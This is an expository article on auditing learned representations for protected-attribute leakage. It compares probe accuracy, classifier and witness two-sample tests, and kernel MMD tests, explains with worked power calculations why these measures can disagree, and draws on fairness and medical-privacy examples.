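# Measuring protected-attribute leakage in learned representations: classifier accuracy, kernel two-sample tests and why they can disagree

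## What it means for a representation to leak a protected attribute

A learned representation is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model computes from an input, such as an X-ray, a paragraph of text or a row in a table, and that later predictors use in place of the input. It leaks a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age group, if the distribution of those numbers differs between the groups the attribute defines. Auditors mostly measure leakage in one of two ways, which can disagree. They either train a classifier to predict the attribute from the representation and compare its accuracy with chance, or statistically test the hypothesis that both groups' representations come from the same distribution.

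### Hiding sex in census records

Much of the research on this problem uses Adult, a dataset of records from the 1994 US Census. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) is one of many papers in which gender is the protected attribute and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) reports that the dataset has 48,842 records with 14 attributes each.

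Suppose a company wants to sell these data to lenders without enabling them to discriminate by sex. It trains an encoder, a neural network that turns each record into a vector Z, called the representation. The company then delivers Z instead of the record. Z should keep what predicts income and lose whatever reveals the protected attribute A, here sex.

A dataset can still reveal sex after the sex column is deleted, because other fields can indicate it. The Adult dataset, for example, records each person's relationship to others in the household, with values such as husband and wife. In *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019), a simple linear classifier using all the fields predicted that men were about 2.39 times as likely as women to have a high income. Without the sex column, the ratio was still 1.95.

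An ordinary encoder does little to prevent leakage either. *Fair Representation* (2021) describes one that compresses each Adult record, without the gender field, into 16 numbers from which a second network can reconstruct the input. A probe, which is a classifier trained on the finished representations to predict the protected attribute, recovered gender with 84.6% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy among women and its accuracy among men, so guessing scores 50% however many there are of each. Plain accuracy should instead be compared with the majority rate, which is the score from always guessing the larger group. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) reduced a probe's plain accuracy on Adult from 85% to about 66%, which is no better than always answering "man", because 66% of the people in the test data were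 men.

In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict gender, race and age from 2018 Alabama census data and from representations of that data in networks pretrained on large collections of tables. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 for guessing). The average AUC across the three attributes was 0.783 on the raw fields, 0.746 on an ordinary network's representation and 0.542 on the representation from a network trained to suppress the attribute. Whether 0.542 counts as leakage depends on the definition.

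### Leakage as a difference between P and Q

Let P be the distribution of Z among women and Q its distribution among men. The representation leaks sex if P ≠ Q. This definition is strict because any difference counts, including a shift in the average, a difference in spread, or a small region of the space where women appear slightly more often than men. If P = Q, then Z and A are statistically independent, so no method can extract any information about a person's sex from Z.

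*What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), an audit of audio models, instead defines leakage as mutual information, the amount by which seeing Z reduces uncertainty about the attribute. Mutual information is zero exactly when P = Q, so the two definitions of no leakage are equivalent. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) uses a narrower definition, "structured leakage", which requires the attribute to correlate with position along a single direction in the space of Z. A flexible classifier can still recover the attribute from some representations that have no structured leakage.

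People measure leakage for two main reasons. The older one in this literature is fairness. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes a data owner who sells representations to a vendor of predictions. The vendor may care only about accuracy and discriminate if that improves it, or may actively want to discriminate. The owner cannot inspect what the vendor will build, but if P = Q, no predictor built on Z alone can favour one group over the other.

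The other reason is privacy. Hospitals increasingly share vectors instead of raw images, and He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, study what a recipient can infer from them. In their medical example, a data holder releases representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. A participating hospital could train a probe using its own patients' clinical records, then apply it to everyone else's vectors to find out who has had a chest tube. Sex is often easy to recover from medical vectors. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026), probes predicted it with balanced accuracies from 68% to 95%, depending on the model and dataset.

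Leakage is a property of a particular vector, so an audit of one vector does not carry over to another from the same model. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, trained a language model to summarize hospital notes without revealing the patient's recorded race in one of its internal vectors. A linear probe on that vector predicted race with 20.3% accuracy, where guessing among the five equally large groups would give 20%. The same kind of probe scored about 32% on the average of the vectors for all the words in the prompt.

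Leakage also does not settle whether a given predictor is unfair, because P ≠ Q describes only what later predictors could do with Z. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found age, race and sex in the internal features of disease detectors for several kinds of medical image, and linked this to gaps in performance between groups. But Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, point out that the last layer of a network weights the features it receives, and may give no weight to the combination that reveals race.

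### Testing whether P and Q are equal

An auditor sees only samples from P and Q, such as the vectors of hundreds or thousands of women and men. Two samples differ a little even when they come from the same distribution, just as two runs of a hundred coin tosses seldom give the same number of heads. A two-sample test helps distinguish these chance differences from a real difference between P and Q.

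The null hypothesis of the test is P = Q. The auditor computes a statistic, a number that tends to grow as the samples become more different. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below a significance level, usually 5%, fixed before looking at the data. Rejecting P = Q when it is true is a false positive, and the significance level limits how often this happens.

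A test's power is the probability that it rejects P = Q when the two distributions differ. Power rises with the number of records and the size of the difference, and it also depends on whether the test statistic responds to that kind of difference. A test with 10% power misses a real difference nine times in ten, so a failure to reject is weak evidence for P = Q unless the power is known to be high.

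*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) audits the features that two X-ray models compute. For each model, it takes the four directions along which the features vary most and tests on each direction whether male and female patients have the same distribution. For a large pretrained model, the p-values were 0.0013 on one direction and below 0.001 on the other three. For a smaller model trained only to detect disease, they ranged from 0.15 to above 0.99. At the 5% level, the tests therefore reject equality on all four directions for the first model and on none for the second. The second model's features may still differ by sex, because these tests would miss a difference along a fifth direction or one that appears only in combinations of directions.

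To compute a p-value one has to know how large the statistic gets by accident. For vectors with many numbers there is seldom a usable formula, and auditors turn to a permutation test:

1. Pool the vectors of both groups and compute the statistic with the true group labels.
2. Shuffle the labels at random, so that "women" and "men" become arbitrary groups of the original sizes, and compute the statistic again.
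3. Repeat this several hundred times or more.
4. Take as the p-value the share of all these labellings, the true one included, whose statistic is at least as large as the true one's.

If P = Q, the labels carry no information about the vectors, so the true labelling is no more likely to stand out than any other. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) notes that the cap on false positives then holds at every sample size, whereas many other methods guarantee it only as samples grow large.

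With very small samples, a permutation test can go through every labelling. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared four Western and four Chinese image generators, each with one bias score, using the absolute difference between the two group averages as its statistic. There are 70 ways to split eight scores into two groups of four. Swapping the two groups leaves the absolute difference unchanged, so at least two splits share the largest value, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. The next smallest is 4/70, which exceeds 5%, so the test can reject only if the real split is the most extreme. It found no significant difference for gender, race or age, but with so little power that result is little evidence that the two groups of generators are equally biased.

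### Total variation distance

A test returns a verdict on whether P and Q differ. To state how much they differ one needs a distance, and the natural one here is total variation distance, or TV. Take any set S of possible values of Z, and compare the share of women whose vector falls in S with the share of men. TV is the largest difference that any choice of S can produce:

TV = max over S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

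It runs from 0, when P = Q, to 1, when the groups do not overlap at all. Imagine an encoder so crude that it gives every person one of four codes:

| Code | Women (P) | Men (Q) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 26% | +4 |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 3 | 22% | 24% | −2 |
| 4 | 18% | 20% | −2 |

The set that contains only code 1 gives a difference of 4 points, and so does the set of codes 3 and 4. No set gives more, so TV = 0.04.

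TV fixes how well the best possible probe can do. Let S be the set of vectors for which a probe answers "woman". The probe is right about a share P(S) of the women and a share 1 − Q(S) of the men, so

balanced accuracy = ½ [P(S) + 1 − Q(S)] = ½ + ½ [P(S) − Q(S)].

Only the last bracket depends on the probe, and its largest possible value is TV. (If the widest gap has the wrong sign, the probe can swap its answers.) Hence

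best possible balanced accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2.

del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, prove the same result in terms of error: the lowest balanced error is (1 − TV)/2. The probe that reaches it is simple to describe. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, show that it names, for each vector, the group in which that vector is more likely. With the four codes, that means answering "woman" for code 1 and "man" for 3 and 4; code 2 can go either way. If it goes to "man", the probe is right about 30% of women and 74% of men, an average of 52%.

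TV also limits unfairness, in one particular sense. A predictor satisfies demographic parity if it gives a positive answer, such as approving a loan, equally often in both groups. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two rates. Now let S be the set of vectors that get a yes. The gap is |P(S) − Q(S)|, the very quantity that TV maximizes, and so

largest demographic parity gap of any yes/no predictor on Z = TV.

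Madras and colleagues use this limit to protect their data owner, since it holds for every predictor a vendor might build, whatever its purpose. The best probe reaches the limit, so a lender who approved exactly the people it labels "woman" would produce the largest gap the limit allows.

In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) found that leakage and the parity gap fell together on a version of Adult with an enlarged income difference between the sexes. When they made P and Q more similar, the best probe's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.58 and the income predictor's parity gap fell from 40 points to 4. The income predictor's AUC also fell, from 0.89 to 0.79. Some loss is unavoidable when the groups' true rates differ. If 30% of men and 10% of women earn more than the threshold, and a predictor predicts yes equally often for both groups, its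 error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 20 points. Partly for this reason, Parikh and colleagues consider demographic parity the wrong goal in many applications. Other criteria, such as equalized odds, compare only people with the same true outcome.

### What 52% implies

Suppose a probe scores 52% balanced accuracy on the lender's vectors. If no better probe exists, then TV = 2 × 0.52 − 1 = 0.04, and the two groups' approval rates can differ by at most 4 percentage points under any yes/no predictor on Z. A lender that uses such a predictor and approves 30% of women would approve between 26% and 34% of men.

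A trained probe can do no better than the best possible one, so its accuracy gives a lower bound on TV but no upper bound (sampling error aside). The 84.6% accuracy on Adult implies a TV of at least 0.69, and the brain-scan results imply values of at least 0.35 to 0.91, depending on the model and dataset. These bounds are informative because they are high. An accuracy of 52% is compatible with a TV of 0.04, but also with a much larger TV that a different probe would have detected. Balunović and colleagues make this objection to adversarial training, the common method in which an encoder learns to defeat a probe during training. They ran it 100 times on a synthetic example, and it rarely produced a representation from which the attribute was truly unrecoverable.

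Even the best possible probe can score close to chance on a representation that still carries some information about the protected attribute. In the practice that He and colleagues call "probe-to-chance", a data holder trains a probe and checks that its score is close to guessing. The four-code encoder would probably pass this check at 52%. But its P and Q differ, so a two-sample test with enough records will almost certainly reject P = Q. *MMD-B-Fair* (Deka and Sutherland, 2023) reports the same conflict in real encoders, for representations on which probes did no better than the majority rate. Since one representation can produce both results, we need to establish what each method measures.

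## Testing for leakage with a classifier

An auditor who wants to draw a conclusion about P and Q from a probe's accuracy has to know how high that accuracy could be by chance. The classifier two-sample test compares the probe's accuracy with what chance could produce and uses the result to decide whether to reject P = Q. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) traces the idea to a 2003 paper by the statistician Jerome Friedman and works out the test's statistical properties.

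### From probe to test

For the lender's vectors, the test runs as follows:

1. Label each woman's vector 1 and each man's vector 0, taking equal numbers of both.
2. Shuffle the vectors and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a binary classifier on the training set.
4. Use the classifier to give each held-out vector a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the vector belongs to a woman. A score above ½ counts as the answer "woman". The test statistic is the share of correct answers.
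5. Compute the p-value of this accuracy, and reject P = Q if it is at or below 5%.

The split in step 2 protects against false positives. Even if P = Q, a large network can score near 100% on its training set by memorizing the labels. But a held-out vector then contains no information about its label, so each prediction is correct with probability ½, whatever the classifier has learned. A badly trained classifier therefore reduces the test's power but does not produce false positives. For the same reason, the auditor can compare any number of architectures and settings, provided the comparison uses only the training set.

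### How high the accuracy has to be

Let n be the number of held-out vectors, counting both groups. If P = Q, the number of correct answers behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. For large n, the accuracy then approximately follows

N(1/2, 1/(4n)),

a normal distribution with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). A normal variable lands more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time, so the test rejects when accuracy exceeds ½ + 1.645/(2√n).

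Now suppose P and Q differ, and the trained classifier would be right with probability ½ + ε on new vectors. Lopez-Paz and Oquab approximate its held-out accuracy by a normal distribution with mean ½ + ε and variance (¼ − ε²)/n. The power is the probability that this variable exceeds the threshold:

power ≈ Φ[(ε√n − 1.645/2) / √(¼ − ε²)].

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table applies both formulas to the 52% probe. The third column gives the whole number of correct answers that an exact coin-tossing calculation requires.

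| Held-out vectors (n) | Smallest significant accuracy | Correct answers needed | Power if the true accuracy is 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.2% | 59 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 527 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 50.8% | 5,083 | 99% |

An observed accuracy of 52% on 1,000 held-out vectors is therefore consistent with chance. On 10,000, it is four standard deviations above chance, and the test decisively rejects P = Q. To detect a true accuracy of 52% with 80% probability, the auditor needs about 3,900 held-out vectors, or 7,700 in total if half are used for training. For a true accuracy of 55%, about 620 held-out vectors are enough.

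The ε in the formula depends on how well the auditor has trained the classifier. A flexible classifier can find complicated differences between P and Q that a simple one misses, but it needs more training data, which leaves less for the held-out set.

The formulas also assume groups of equal size. With unequal groups, the auditor can use balanced accuracy as the statistic and find the threshold by permutation.

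### Accuracy quoted without a test

Many audits follow the first four steps above, training a probe on one part of the data and scoring it on another, but then report only the accuracy and the chance level. The reader cannot tell from those two numbers whether luck could explain the gap.

*What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (November 2026) trains probes to predict a speaker's gender from the vectors of four audio models, and reports balanced accuracies from 0.73 to 1.00, where chance is 0.50. Each accuracy is an average over 20 random splits of 100 two-second clips, with 25 clips held out each time. The paper gives standard deviations across the splits but no p-value for the gender probes. If the held-out clips were independent, a single run would need 18 correct answers out of 25, or 72%, to be significant, so the lowest of the four results would barely pass.

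The clips are not independent, however, because they come from only five people, three men and two women. The same speakers can appear in both training and held-out clips, so a probe can score well by recognizing individual voices, even if nothing about those voices is typical of men or women in general. The paper therefore limits its gender results to the speakers it evaluated. To test for a difference between men and women in general, an auditor would have to treat speakers rather than clips as the unit and shuffle the gender labels between speakers. There are only ten ways to choose which two of the five speakers to label "female", so the smallest possible p-value is 1/10, and even a perfectly accurate probe could not give a result significant at the 5% level.

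Liu and colleagues avoid that problem in their audit of hospital notes by assigning each patient entirely to training or entirely to testing. They measure leakage as the absolute distance between a probe's accuracy and the 20% expected from guessing among five groups. This distance is almost never zero, even without leakage. With their 2,500 test cases, accuracy under pure guessing has a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, so the distance would average about 0.6 points. On the vector they had tried to clean, they found a distance of only 0.3 points. A test would not reject chance accuracy there, since the threshold is about 21.3%. The 32% accuracy on the averaged vectors is 15 standard deviations above chance. The audit could have missed weak leakage, because a probe with a true accuracy of 21% would fall short of significance about two times in three.

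### Tests that keep the score

Accuracy records only whether each prediction is right, so it treats a score of 0.51 the same as 0.99. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that these right-or-wrong outcomes can have high variance and that a test could use a continuous measure instead, as several later tests do.

Cheng and Cloninger (2019), in *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks*, use the logit of a score s, log[s/(1 − s)]. They train a network on half of the data, and their statistic is the mean logit of one group's held-out vectors minus the mean logit of the other's. For groups of equal size, the ideal logit at a vector z is log[p(z)/q(z)], where p and q are the probability densities of P and Q. It is positive where women are more common than men and negative where men are more common. For the four-code encoder, it is 0.14 for code 1, 0 for code 2, −0.09 for code 3 and −0.11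 for code 4.

The ratio p(z)/q(z) has a special role in statistics. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if both distributions are known, no test at the same significance level has more power than one based on this likelihood ratio. An auditor does not know P or Q, and estimating the density of a vector with hundreds of entries is close to hopeless. Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, point out that a classifier makes this unnecessary. By Bayes' theorem,

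p(z)/q(z) = (number of men / number of women) × s(z)/(1 − s(z)),

where s(z) is now the true probability that a vector z from the pooled data belongs to a woman. Any classifier that estimates this probability well therefore supplies an approximate likelihood ratio. Their first statistic is the average log ratio over one group's vectors. They prove that no test has more power in the limit of large samples, provided the estimated probability converges to the true one everywhere at once. They themselves call this condition "somewhat strong and artificial".

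Their second statistic is the variance of the estimated probabilities. If P = Q, then s(z) is the same for every vector, namely the overall share of women, and its variance is zero. Kim, Lee and Lei (2018), in *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression*, build a test on the same fact. They estimate s(z) with any regression method and average its squared distance from the share of women π:

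T = average of (s(z) − π)² over all vectors.

The likelihood ratio becomes extreme where one group is very rare and is undefined where s(z) = 1, which is one reason to avoid it. The squared distance is always between 0 and 1.

Kim and colleagues also show that a version of this test reliably detects a difference once the true value of T exceeds a constant multiple of the regression's expected squared error. An auditor can then use known results about regression to estimate how much data the test might need. For a nearest-neighbour method on vectors with D entries, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(2+D)) if s(z) changes smoothly. For the 16-number representation of Adult described earlier, that is n^(−1/9), so halving the error takes 512 times as many records. If the vectors lie near a surface of lower dimension, the rate depends on the dimension of the surface instead. With four dimensions,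 halving the error takes only eight times as many records.

The choice of regression method matters in simple cases too. If P and Q are normal distributions that differ only in their means, the optimal test is Hotelling's T². Kim and colleagues prove that their test matches it for large samples when the regression method is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classifier designed for such data.

### The witness test

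Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, give a general form for tests that compare average scores. A witness function h assigns a number to each vector, and the statistic is the difference between the groups' held-out averages:

τ = average of h among women − average of h among men.

The logit is one possible witness. Accuracy also fits this form, because balanced accuracy equals ½ + τ/2 when h is 1 if the classifier predicts "woman" and 0 if it predicts "man".

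Whether the test detects a difference depends on how far apart the averages are and on how much the scores vary within each group. For equal groups with n held-out vectors in total, τ has a variance of 2(Var_P h + Var_Q h)/n, where Var_P h and Var_Q h are the variances of the scores among women and among men. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

SNR(h) = (mean_P h − mean_Q h) / √[2(Var_P h + Var_Q h)],

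and for large n the power at the 5% level is

power ≈ Φ[√n × SNR(h) − 1.645].

If h is a yes/no answer that is right with probability ½ + ε in both groups, then SNR(h) = ε/√(¼ − ε²), which gives almost the same result as Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula. The test is one-sided because the auditor trains h to be higher for women, so a difference in the other direction would not confirm what h has learned. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) uses a one-sided threshold for its learned witness for the same reason.

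The formula also shows that more held-out data help only if training produces an h whose mean differs between P and Q. Otherwise, SNR(h) is zero and the power stays at 5% however many vectors the auditor holds out.

The auditor therefore wants the h with the highest SNR. Maximizing this ratio directly is awkward, because neural networks usually train on small batches of data, and an SNR computed from a small batch is a biased estimate. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, prove that ordinary squared loss leads to the same function. With labels of 1 for women and 0 for men, and equal groups, the loss is

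L(h) = ½ mean_P (1 − h)² + ½ mean_Q h².

The proof starts from the fact that adding a constant to h, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the SNR unchanged. These operations do change the loss, so consider the rescaled version of h with the lowest loss. That lowest loss is

¼ / (1 + SNR(h)²).

Kübler and colleagues obtain this formula by direct calculation, but linear regression gives a shorter derivation. Finding the best rescaling of h amounts to regressing the label on h. The loss that remains is the variance of the label, which is ¼, times 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the label and h. In the pooled data, the covariance of label and score is τ/4, and the variance of the score is ½(Var_P h + Var_Q h) + τ²/4, with τ now standing for the true difference in means. It follows that

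r² = τ² / [τ² + 2(Var_P h + Var_Q h)] = SNR(h)² / (1 + SNR(h)²),

and substituting this into ¼(1 − r²) gives the formula.

A higher SNR thus means a lower loss after rescaling. Let h* be the function with the lowest loss. If another function had a higher SNR, its best rescaling would have a lower loss than h*, which is impossible. So h* has the highest SNR, and no other witness gives the test more power in large samples.

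This function has a simple form:

h*(z) = p(z) / [p(z) + q(z)],

the probability that a vector z belongs to a woman. A classifier trained with the usual log loss aims at the same function, so standard software can produce a good witness. (With unequal groups, the loss has to give each vector in the smaller group more weight.) Kübler and colleagues use an automated tool that selects, tunes and combines models within a time limit, by default five minutes. They still recommend a classical t-test for a single normally distributed number that can differ only in its mean.

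The ideal witness h* takes the values 0.536, 0.500, 0.478 and 0.474 on the four codes. Its loss is 0.2494, compared with 0.25 for giving everyone a score of ½, so there is little to learn about any one person from their code. Its SNR is 0.049, which would give a power of about 46% with 1,000 held-out vectors. The table's 35% is lower because thresholding discards how strongly each code points to one group. A trained witness would do somewhat worse than h*.

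The squared-loss result supports using h* as the score, while the Neyman–Pearson lemma supports the log of the likelihood ratio, but the two are practically interchangeable when leakage is weak. When h* is close to ½, its logit is very nearly 4(h* − ½), and rescaling does not affect the SNR. The scores differ more when some vectors almost certainly belong to one group, because the logit gives those few vectors a very large weight, while h* cannot exceed 1.

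### Permuting the scores

A continuous score has no coin-tossing formula, so the auditor either relies on the normal approximation or runs a permutation test. The permutation test takes little compute here. Because h is fixed before the auditor turns to the held-out set, shuffling the group labels leaves every score unchanged. As Kübler and colleagues emphasize, the auditor can therefore compute each score once, store it and recompute only the difference in averages after each shuffle, without retraining the classifier.

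The tests of Cai and colleagues and Kim and colleagues do not have this advantage. Cai and colleagues fit the classifier and compute the statistic on the same data. The fitted probabilities will vary somewhat even if P = Q, because the classifier fits chance patterns in the sample. To learn how much, the auditor has to shuffle the labels and refit the classifier each time. Kim and colleagues' test would need retraining even if the data were split. Its statistic compares scores with the overall share of women and never uses the labels of the vectors it scores, so shuffling held-out labels would not change it. If one fit takes five minutes, 200 shuffles with retraining take almost 17 hours, while 200 shuffles with stored scores take a fraction of a second.

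### What splitting the data costs

The drawback of splitting the data is that each vector can be used for training or testing, but not both. Holding out more vectors increases n in the power formula but leaves fewer for training h. According to *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* (2026), statisticians have used such splits in significance testing since a 1975 paper by Cox, and power can vary enormously with the fraction assigned to each part.

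In *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, Kübler and colleagues examined the fraction of data used for training. They drew 100 points from each of two synthetic distributions, P and Q, which both consist of nine clusters but differ in the clusters' orientation. When they fixed the learning method's settings in advance, the witness tests had the most power with an even split, but tests that used all the data without splitting had even more. When the method also had to choose among ten candidate settings, the witness tests did best with more than half of the data in training. The best fraction is generally unknown, and they recommend an even split by default.

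The p-value also depends on the random split. An auditor who repeats the test with new splits until one of them rejects will have a false-positive rate above 5%. *SPARK* (2026), which tests how well a statistical model fits its data, instead divides the data into several parts and computes one p-value for each way of assigning the parts to training and testing. It then combines the p-values with a method that remains valid when they depend on one another.

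Cross-fitting recovers more of the lost data. The auditor divides the vectors into parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the others, so every vector is used for both training and testing. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, use cross-fitting to check whether a classifier's predicted probabilities match reality. They train a second classifier to tell real labels from labels drawn from those predictions, and use its AUC as the test statistic. Cross-fitted scores are not independent, because each vector helps train the classifiers that score vectors in the other parts, so the usual formulas for the null distribution need a new justification. Chen and Lei provide one for large samples, provided the training procedure is stable, meaning roughly that changing one training record hardly changes the scores.

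## Testing for leakage with a learned kernel

A classifier test relies on a single function, the witness h, which is fixed during training. The test checks only whether the mean of h on the held-out vectors differs between the groups. A kernel test compares vectors in pairs and rejects P = Q if vectors from the same group are, on average, more alike than vectors from different groups. The function that separates the groups therefore depends partly on the held-out vectors, which increases power when training has gone badly but reduces it when training has gone well.

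### Similarity within and between groups

A kernel k(x, y) gives the similarity of two vectors. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp[−‖x − y‖² / (2ℓ²)],

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the vectors and ℓ is the kernel's width. The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for vectors several widths apart. Formally, a kernel has to equal the inner product φ(x)·φ(y) of two lists of features, which may be infinitely long.

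The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares average similarities:

MMD² = mean k(woman, other woman) + mean k(man, other man) − 2 × mean k(woman, man),

with everyone drawn independently at random. In terms of features, the MMD is the distance between the women's average feature list and the men's. It is therefore never negative, and it is zero if P = Q.

Suppose Z is a single number, equal to −1 for half of the women, 1 for the other half and 0 for every man. A Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives a similarity of 1 at distance 0, 0.607 at distance 1 and 0.135 at distance 2.

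- Two random women have the same number half of the time and are 2 apart otherwise, so their mean similarity is (1 + 0.135)/2 = 0.568.
- Two men always have a similarity of 1.
- A woman and a man are always 1 apart, with a similarity of 0.607.

Hence MMD² = 0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 ≈ 0.35.

Both groups have a mean of 0, so comparing their means would miss this difference. With the product kernel k(x, y) = xy, the MMD is the absolute difference between the two means, so it is zero here although P ≠ Q. A kernel is called characteristic if its MMD is zero only when P = Q. Gaussian kernels of every width are characteristic.

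The guarantee applies to the true distributions, but an auditor has only samples. With a kernel width of 10 instead of 1, MMD² in the example is still positive but falls to 0.00007. A test with this kernel would need several hundred people of each sex to detect a difference that is obvious from a handful of people.

### How the estimate behaves

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the vectors of n women and y₁, …, yₙ those of n men. (For kernel tests n counts the vectors in each group, so the total is 2n.) Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, estimate MMD² by averaging

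H_ij = [k(x_i, x_j) − k(x_i, y_j)] + [k(y_i, y_j) − k(y_i, x_j)]

over all pairs with i ≠ j. Including i = j would count the similarity of each vector to itself and inflate the result. Without those terms the estimate is correct on average, which means that it is sometimes negative when P = Q.

How much the estimate varies depends on whether P and Q differ. Define

f(z) = mean similarity of z to women − mean similarity of z to men.

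This is the MMD's own witness function, and the difference between its mean among women and its mean among men is exactly MMD². Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, derive a simple form for the variance of the estimate:

variance = (4/n)(Var_P f + Var_Q f) + C/[n(n − 1)],

where C does not depend on n. If P = Q, then f is zero everywhere and only the term with C remains, so the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If P ≠ Q, the term with f usually dominates for large n. The error then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and the estimate approximately follows a normal distribution centred on the true MMD².

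The estimate's distribution under P = Q is harder to use. For large n, n times the estimate behaves like a weighted sum of squared normal variables, minus its mean, with weights that depend on the kernel and the unknown distribution. Auditors therefore usually set the threshold by permuting the labels. Shuffling the labels does not change the similarity between any two vectors, so auditors can compute the 2n × 2n similarity table once and, for each shuffle, sum its entries according to the new labels.

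Wei and colleagues also point out that, contrary to a common claim, the term with f can vanish even when the MMD is positive. This happens in the example with −1, 0 and 1. By symmetry, f has the same value at −1 and 1, and all men have the same number, so f does not vary within either group. Such cases are not a problem for the test, because a positive MMD² with so little noise is easy to detect. They cannot arise with a Gaussian kernel if the vectors of both groups spread over regions of space rather than isolated points.

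### The power formula

Let r be the permutation threshold for n times the estimate, and let σ² = 4(Var_P f + Var_Q f). When P ≠ Q, the normal approximation gives

power ≈ Φ[√n × MMD²/σ − r/(√n × σ)].

As n grows, r settles to a constant. The part with r therefore fades, and the power depends mainly on the ratio

J = MMD²/σ.

One possible kernel for the four-code encoder is 1 if two people have the same code and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences between the groups' shares of each code, 0.04² + 0² + 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0024. The witness f is 0.04, 0, −0.02 and −0.02 on the four codes, which makes σ about 0.070 and J about 0.034. The threshold r is about 2.4.

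With 500 women and 500 men, the test's power is about 22%. If P = Q, the estimate would exceed 2.4/500 = 0.0048 by chance in 5% of samples, and that threshold is twice the true MMD². With 5,000 of each, the power is about 97%.

On the same 1,000 vectors, the ideal witness test had 46% power, and a test based on the best possible probe's accuracy had 35%. The kernel test does worse here because it has to estimate f from the vectors it is testing. If the auditor knew f beforehand and used it as a fixed witness, the expected difference would still be 0.0024, but the standard deviation would be half as large, which would raise the power to the same 46%. However, the same-code kernel needs no training, so the auditor can use every vector for the test and doesn't need to know which codes differ.

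### Where a single Gaussian width fails

For vectors of continuous numbers, the auditor has to choose a kernel, and a Gaussian kernel can work poorly whatever its width. Liu, Xu and colleagues show this on a version of Blob, a synthetic dataset that researchers often use to check two-sample tests.

Each point in Blob has two coordinates. Both P and Q consist of nine equally common clusters, centred on a three-by-three grid with a spacing of 1. In P every cluster is round, with a variance of 0.03 in each coordinate. Q has the same centres and variances, but the two coordinates are correlated in all but the middle cluster, which makes the other eight narrow ovals. The correlation runs from −0.67 to −0.87 in four of these and from 0.67 to 0.87 in the other four, which lean the opposite way.

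These leanings cancel out across clusters, so P and Q have the same overall covariance. They also have the same mean, and each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both. To tell P from Q, a test has to detect the shape of individual clusters.

A Gaussian kernel with a width near 1 gives two typical points of the same cluster a similarity of about 0.95 or more, whether the cluster is round or oval. A width near 0.1 is small enough to distinguish the two shapes, but each point has an appreciable similarity to only a few others, so the estimate becomes noisy. An intermediate width is a compromise, but the similarity still depends only on the distance between two points, so it falls off equally fast in every direction and in every part of the space. A kernel stretched along one diagonal would suit four of the ovals but would be stretched in the wrong direction for the other four.

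The Gaussian kernel is still characteristic, so with enough data it will detect the difference. But Liu, Xu and colleagues found that even with the best width, it had a lower J and lower power than a learned kernel. A representation could have the same structure if, for example, its clusters corresponded to occupations and the relation between two entries of Z differed by sex in a way that varied by occupation.

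### Training a deep kernel

Their remedy is to compute similarities on the output of a neural network:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] × q(x, y).

Here φ is a network that turns each vector into a list of features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the original vectors, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. In Blob, this kernel can make similarity fall quickly across an oval's width and slowly along its length, with a different orientation in each cluster.

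The terms ε and q act as a safeguard. If training goes so wrong that the network gives every vector the same features, κ is always 1, the bracket equals 1, and k reduces to q, an ordinary Gaussian kernel. Liu, Xu and colleagues prove that k is characteristic for any network as long as ε is positive. Multiplying by q also prevents two very distant vectors from counting as similar just because their features coincide.

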